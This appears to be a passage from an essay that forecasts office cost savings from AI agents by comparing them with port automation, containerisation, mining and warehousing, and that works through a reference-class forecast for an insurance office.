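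Reliability is improving quickly as well. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 50 percent of groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 74 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 83 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra in 92 percent. The companies released all four models within about four months, and each company's newer model failed roughly half as many groups as its older one.

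A bad start with AI also costs less, because a firm that dislikes a tool can usually stop paying for it without a write-off like Auckland's. Firms can then try again with the next model, so disappointing results in one year are weaker evidence about the next year than they would be at a port. The companies building data centres are much more like terminal owners, since they have to pay for the equipment whether or not customers use it.

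Organisations have not improved as fast as the models. Google still had people involved in 88 percent of code changes after AI had begun writing most of its code. A better model doesn't by itself remove the need to choose a project, wait for an experiment or check the result. The contrast between Google's report and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that these steps limit the overall gain more at some firms than at others.

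AI is improving so fast that measurements of it go out of date almost as soon as they appear. METR's second trial, published in February 2026, used data on tools from the previous year. By that November, the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index was more than sixteen times the best score during the trial. Published AI results often describe models that users have already replaced, whereas terminals usually keep using their cranes for years after the crane rates are published.

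## Choosing past cases and adjusting an AI forecast

A firm deciding whether to buy AI agents has to use past cases to forecast its gain, because it can't wait for studies of the models it will be using next year. The forecast depends heavily on which cases the firm picks and how it adjusts for the differences between them and AI.

### Writers who have compared AI with ports

Marcelo Rinesi makes the most direct comparison, in a commentary on Brian Potter's article *Do U.S. Ports Need More Automation?* Rinesi reports Potter's finding that some of the world's most efficient ports are highly automated and others aren't, and that automation improved performance in some places but did little or made it worse in others. Rinesi thinks the lesson applies even to pure office work. A firm can automate a task successfully and still lose money, because the task wasn't limiting its profits or because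 the steps before and after it couldn't keep up. Occasionally, a small improvement to one key step multiplies the whole firm's output. Rinesi expects AI to work best in simple companies, where managers can identify those key steps. This is plausible, but Rinesi names no companies and gives no figures for returns.

The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) says in *The Final Bottleneck* that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, but AI has reversed that. One open-source project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting in February 2026. Proposed changes that wait too long become outdated and unusable, so the maintainers of another project automatically reject those from people they don't already trust. Ronacher compares this to the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn the bottleneck, and faster spinning then made fibre the bottleneck. The textile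 history is fairly encouraging, since each new bottleneck led to further inventions and output kept rising.

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that the main obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health are political, so better software won't remove them. Land-use rules drive up the cost of city housing, and permits and lawsuits delay power lines. The cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what Dourado calls industry dysfunction. Media is the one industry Dourado was sure AI would disrupt, but it is only about 2 percent of world GDP.

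Ports support this argument as an explanation of slow adoption. The US East Coast contract rules out new fully automated terminals, however good the machines become. But the argument doesn't explain what happened in Auckland, where the port was free to automate and the software didn't work. Dourado also admits to wrongly dismissing online video in the late 1990s after watching a clip at one frame a second, but adds that it would have been right to predict that video would contribute little to economic growth.

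In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change each take time. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Another obstacle is that tests can overstate how well a tool works. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the benefits arrive when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that this would hold even if AI systems could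 improve themselves.

### How AI differs from port machinery

*The Real AI Deploys Itself* argues that copies of an AI system could share everything they learn, and that fitting AI into a firm "mostly comes down to learning a new job quickly". If so, the thousandth office to install an agent would benefit from the problems solved at the first 999. Auckland got much less help from earlier projects, because its supplier had to adapt software from other terminals to a different kind of vehicle.

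However, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, and that privacy concerns limit what AI companies can learn from their customers. Copying therefore spreads general skills faster than local knowledge. For example, a new agent may be very good at accounting but not have been told which customer always disputes the first invoice.

AI can also improve after a firm installs it, and may help with exceptions. Vernon's *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* proposes that agents stop work when they are too uncertain and call a person, who responds within seconds or minutes. Waymo's driverless taxis already do this. Staff record each stoppage and try to remove its cause, for example by adding written instructions or changing the procedure. If 8 percent of cases stop an agent at first, and staff halve the remaining stoppages each quarter, the rate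 falls to 1 percent after nine months.

That depends on the agent recognising when it is likely to be wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models often failed one version of a question and passed close variants, so fixing one case may not prevent the next failure. An agent that makes a mistake without any sign of uncertainty won't stop, so someone has to find the error later.

AI users also need less fixed equipment than terminal owners do. Levinson notes that an automated terminal's hardware and custom software are fixed costs, so the owner can lose money if fewer containers arrive than expected. Equipment that costs $75 million a year adds $75 to the cost of each container move at a million moves a year, but $107 at 700,000. An office that pays for agents by use avoids this problem because its bill falls when it has less work.

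Offices still have to pay to fit AI to their own work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates that AI could technically do 80 percent of computer vision tasks. After counting the cost of customising systems for each business, it found that only 23 percent of workers' tasks, measured by pay, were feasible and worth automating. Brookings expects the economics of language models to be similar. The gap is probably smaller for today's agents, which can follow instructions in plain English, but a vendor's list of tasks that AI can do will still include some that aren't worth automating.

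AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself repeatedly, and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. This prediction matters a great deal for a forecast of the economy in 2040, but less for an office signing a three-year contract, unless the change comes early in that range.

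### Containers, mines and warehouses

The shipping container produced far larger gains than driverless cranes have. According to Kuehne+Nagel's *US marine terminals*, one crane and its gang can handle 500 to 800 tonnes of containerised cargo an hour. Before containers, dockworkers moved most general cargo piece by piece or in slings. If we assume a gang lifted one tonne every three minutes, it handled 20 tonnes an hour, so the container crane handles 25 to 40 times as much. Any realistic figure for the sling would still give a very large gain.

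The gain from containers was so large because the industry changed nearly everything around the crane. Shipping lines built ships to hold containers, ports laid out large open yards, and trucks and trains carried the same boxes inland. Terminals that later automated their yards mostly kept the same ships, boxes and inland transport, so they had much less left to gain.

Many of the benefits also went to new places. *To Understand Automation's Impacts, Consider the History of Ports* (Morris, 2017) describes how Oakland took cargo from San Francisco, where dockworkers still did much of the work by hand. By 1969 Oakland was the world's second-largest container port by tonnage. In some older city ports, including San Francisco, London and New York, close to 90 percent of dockworkers lost their jobs within 15 years. A researcher who studied only San Francisco's docks might have concluded that containers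 had failed. If AI follows the same pattern, the largest gains will be at new firms organised around it, and surveys of established offices will miss them.

Electricity and tractors were slow to produce gains too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* reports that only 4 percent of American farms had a tractor by 1920, although mechanised farming eventually raised US GDP by 8 percent. If that increase took 35 years, it added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

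Mining and warehousing are closer to the ports in scale. McKinsey reports that some early adopters in mining improved costs and productivity by 20 to 40 percent, and that estimates of the improvement in warehousing are 10 to 30 percent. It uses these figures to show that ports have lagged behind, but the cost savings look similar, with midpoints of 30 percent for mining, 25 for ports and 20 for warehousing. Ports compare badly mainly because McKinsey's respondents thought the ports had also become slower.

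The mining figure is probably too high for a typical mine, because it covers "some early movers" and leaves out companies that tried automation and gained little. McKinsey names no mines or warehouses and doesn't separate costs from productivity. A mine can also keep a stockpile of ore between its trucks and its crusher, so a stopped truck does less harm than a stopped vehicle at a quay. Many offices are more like mines in this respect, because work can wait in an inbox.

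### Reference-class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a method in 1979 for using past cases like these. The forecaster finds a set of similar projects, called a reference class, and starts from their results rather than from the plan for the new project. A plan leaves out problems that nobody has thought of, but past results include the problems that earlier planners missed. The forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the new project:

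forecast = average past result + b × (this promise − average past promise)

Here b measures how much the actual gain has risen with each extra percentage point promised. It is 0 if promises have been unrelated to results, and 1 if each extra point promised has brought an extra point of gain. At ports, the midpoint of the promised range was a 40 percent cost saving, and the midpoint of the reported range was 25 percent. The forecast for a new project that promises 40 percent is therefore 25 percent, whatever the value of b. If b were 0.5, the forecast for a promise of 60 percent would be 35 percent. Estimating b would require the promised and actual savings for each terminal, but McKinsey published only ranges.

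The method is easy to abuse, because different cases give very different answers to someone who has been promised a 40 percent saving:

| Past case | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Auckland's automated yard | A write-off |
| Warehousing | About 20% |
| Automated ports | About 25% |
| Early adopters in mining | About 30% |
| Containerisation | Over 90% less dock labour per tonne |

Forecasters can find real cases to support either scepticism or enthusiasm, such as Auckland or the shipping container. The best protection against choosing cases to fit a view is to decide which projects count before looking at how they turned out. For a forecast about AI in an office, a sensible rule would be to include every project in which an existing organisation bought machines or software to take over work from its staff. That rule includes cancelled projects like Auckland's and excludes new container ports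 like Oakland's. It also helps to try more than one set of projects and see how much the forecast changes.

Some critics think that no past technology belongs in AI's reference class. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual early effects wouldn't necessarily make AI a normal technology. This is a reasonable objection to basing long-range forecasts on past technologies, since tractors and cranes didn't help design their successors. But oliviahelens also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Past cases are therefore a reasonable starting point for an office budget over the next few years, even for someone who expects AI to be extraordinary later.

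### Why AI forecasts were too low and port forecasts too high

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

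| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
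| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

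This record can be consistent with the overly optimistic port forecasts because the two sets of forecasts were about different things. Most of Todd's forecasts are about what AI can do, how much people use it and how much they pay for it, while McKinsey's respondents overestimated what a buyer would gain. Revenue is an especially poor measure of a buyer's gain because every dollar AI companies receive is a cost to their customers. McKinsey estimated in its article on ports that at least $10 billion had gone into port automation, yet the results were disappointing.

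Todd found that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect so far on GDP and employment, the outcomes closest to a realised gain. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's analysis also implies that effects on growth could look modest for a couple of decades.

The record of AI forecasters looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The fourth was about capability, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger tracks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and five are too few to show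 much. Still, its results fit the view that forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting what happens at work.

If AI improves faster than expected, agents may be able to take over more of an office's work than the contract assumed. Todd's findings therefore give a buyer reason to raise the estimate of how much work agents can do, but not to assume that each hour of that work will save as much as the vendor promised.

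### A forecast for one office

Suppose a vendor promises that AI agents will cut an insurance office's costs by 40 percent. The vendor assumes that agents will take over half of the office's work, measured by cost, and that this work will then cost 20 percent of what it does now, including the agents' fees and some human checking. The ports give a first estimate of 25 percent.

The office should then adjust only for ways it is likely to differ from a port. The 25 percent already reflects the usual trouble with software, staff and exceptions, so subtracting for that trouble again would make the forecast too low.

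The forecast needs a full adjustment for the share of work covered. Nearly every container in an automated yard goes through the automated cranes, so most ports automate about as much of the yard's work as they planned. Agents, however, may be worth using on much less of an office's work than the vendor expected. If a trial suggests they are worth using on 40 percent of the work instead of 50, the estimate falls proportionally, from 25 to 20 percent.

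Exceptions need a smaller adjustment. Suppose the vendor allowed for staff to redo 2.5 percent of cases, the trial finds 5 percent, and redoing a case takes twice as long as doing it by hand from the start. The extra work costs 5 percent of what the work that agents take over originally cost, or 2 percent of the office's whole budget. The central forecast subtracts only one percentage point because the port result already includes some unexpected exceptions.

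Hidden errors would cost the office more. If staff have to check every case, and checking takes 25 percent of the original time instead of the 5 percent the vendor assumed, the saving shrinks by another 20 percent of the original cost of that work. Ports have little experience of hidden errors, because a stopped crane is obvious. The low forecast therefore subtracts the full 20 percent.

Redesigning the work can raise the saving. The office could abolish a second approval that takes up 4 percent of its budget. Managers have agreed but haven't started, so the central forecast counts half of that saving. The office could have made this change without AI, so the saving isn't a gain from the agents, though it still belongs in the budget forecast.

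The last adjustment is for time. The table assumes that savings build up steadily until the agents are in full use, and that installing them costs 5 percent of one year's budget.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, from ports | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of work agents take over (vendor assumed 50%) | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Estimate adjusted for that share | 15% | 20% | 30% |
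| Exceptions and checking | −6 points | −1 point | None |
| Redesign | None | +2 points | +4 points |
| Yearly saving at full use | 9% | 21% | 34% |
| Time to full use | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Average yearly saving over three years | 4% | 16% | 30% |

The central forecast is therefore a saving of 21 percent a year once everything works, and an average of 16 percent over the first three years. These figures leave out failed projects, because McKinsey's results came from ports that were running automated equipment. If one office in ten abandons its project and loses its installation costs, the three-year average falls from 16 to about 14 percent.

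The range is a judgement, not a statistical interval, because the trial results are invented and the port figures come from the opinions of about 40 people. The estimate depends less on the choice of reference class than on the share of work that agents take over. Starting from the warehousing midpoint instead of the ports gives a central saving of 17 percent at full use, and starting from mining gives 25 percent. Raising the share of work that agents take over from 30 to 60 percent adds 15 points to the estimate. With the other assumptions at their central values, agents would have to take over nearly 80 percent of the work to deliver the promised 40 percent saving.

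The office can measure that share before it signs the contract. It could give the agents 500 ordinary cases picked at random from the previous year, instead of examples chosen by the vendor. If they completed 40 percent correctly, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Staff should also record how long they spend checking each case. If checking took a quarter of the time they originally spent handling a case, the office should move towards the low forecast, even if the agents rarely made mistakes.

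After installation, the most important figure is the combined cost of wages and AI agents per completed case. Saving staff time doesn't cut this cost unless the office pays for fewer hours or handles more work with the same people. If the cost per case hadn't fallen after a year, even the low forecast would be too optimistic. A growing queue of cases waiting for human review would be an earlier warning that the bottleneck had only moved to the reviewers.

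The office should rerun the same 500 cases whenever a new model comes out. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, so the share of work agents can do may change considerably during a three-year contract. If a new model completed 60 percent of the cases without needing more checking, the office would have good reason to move towards the high forecast.
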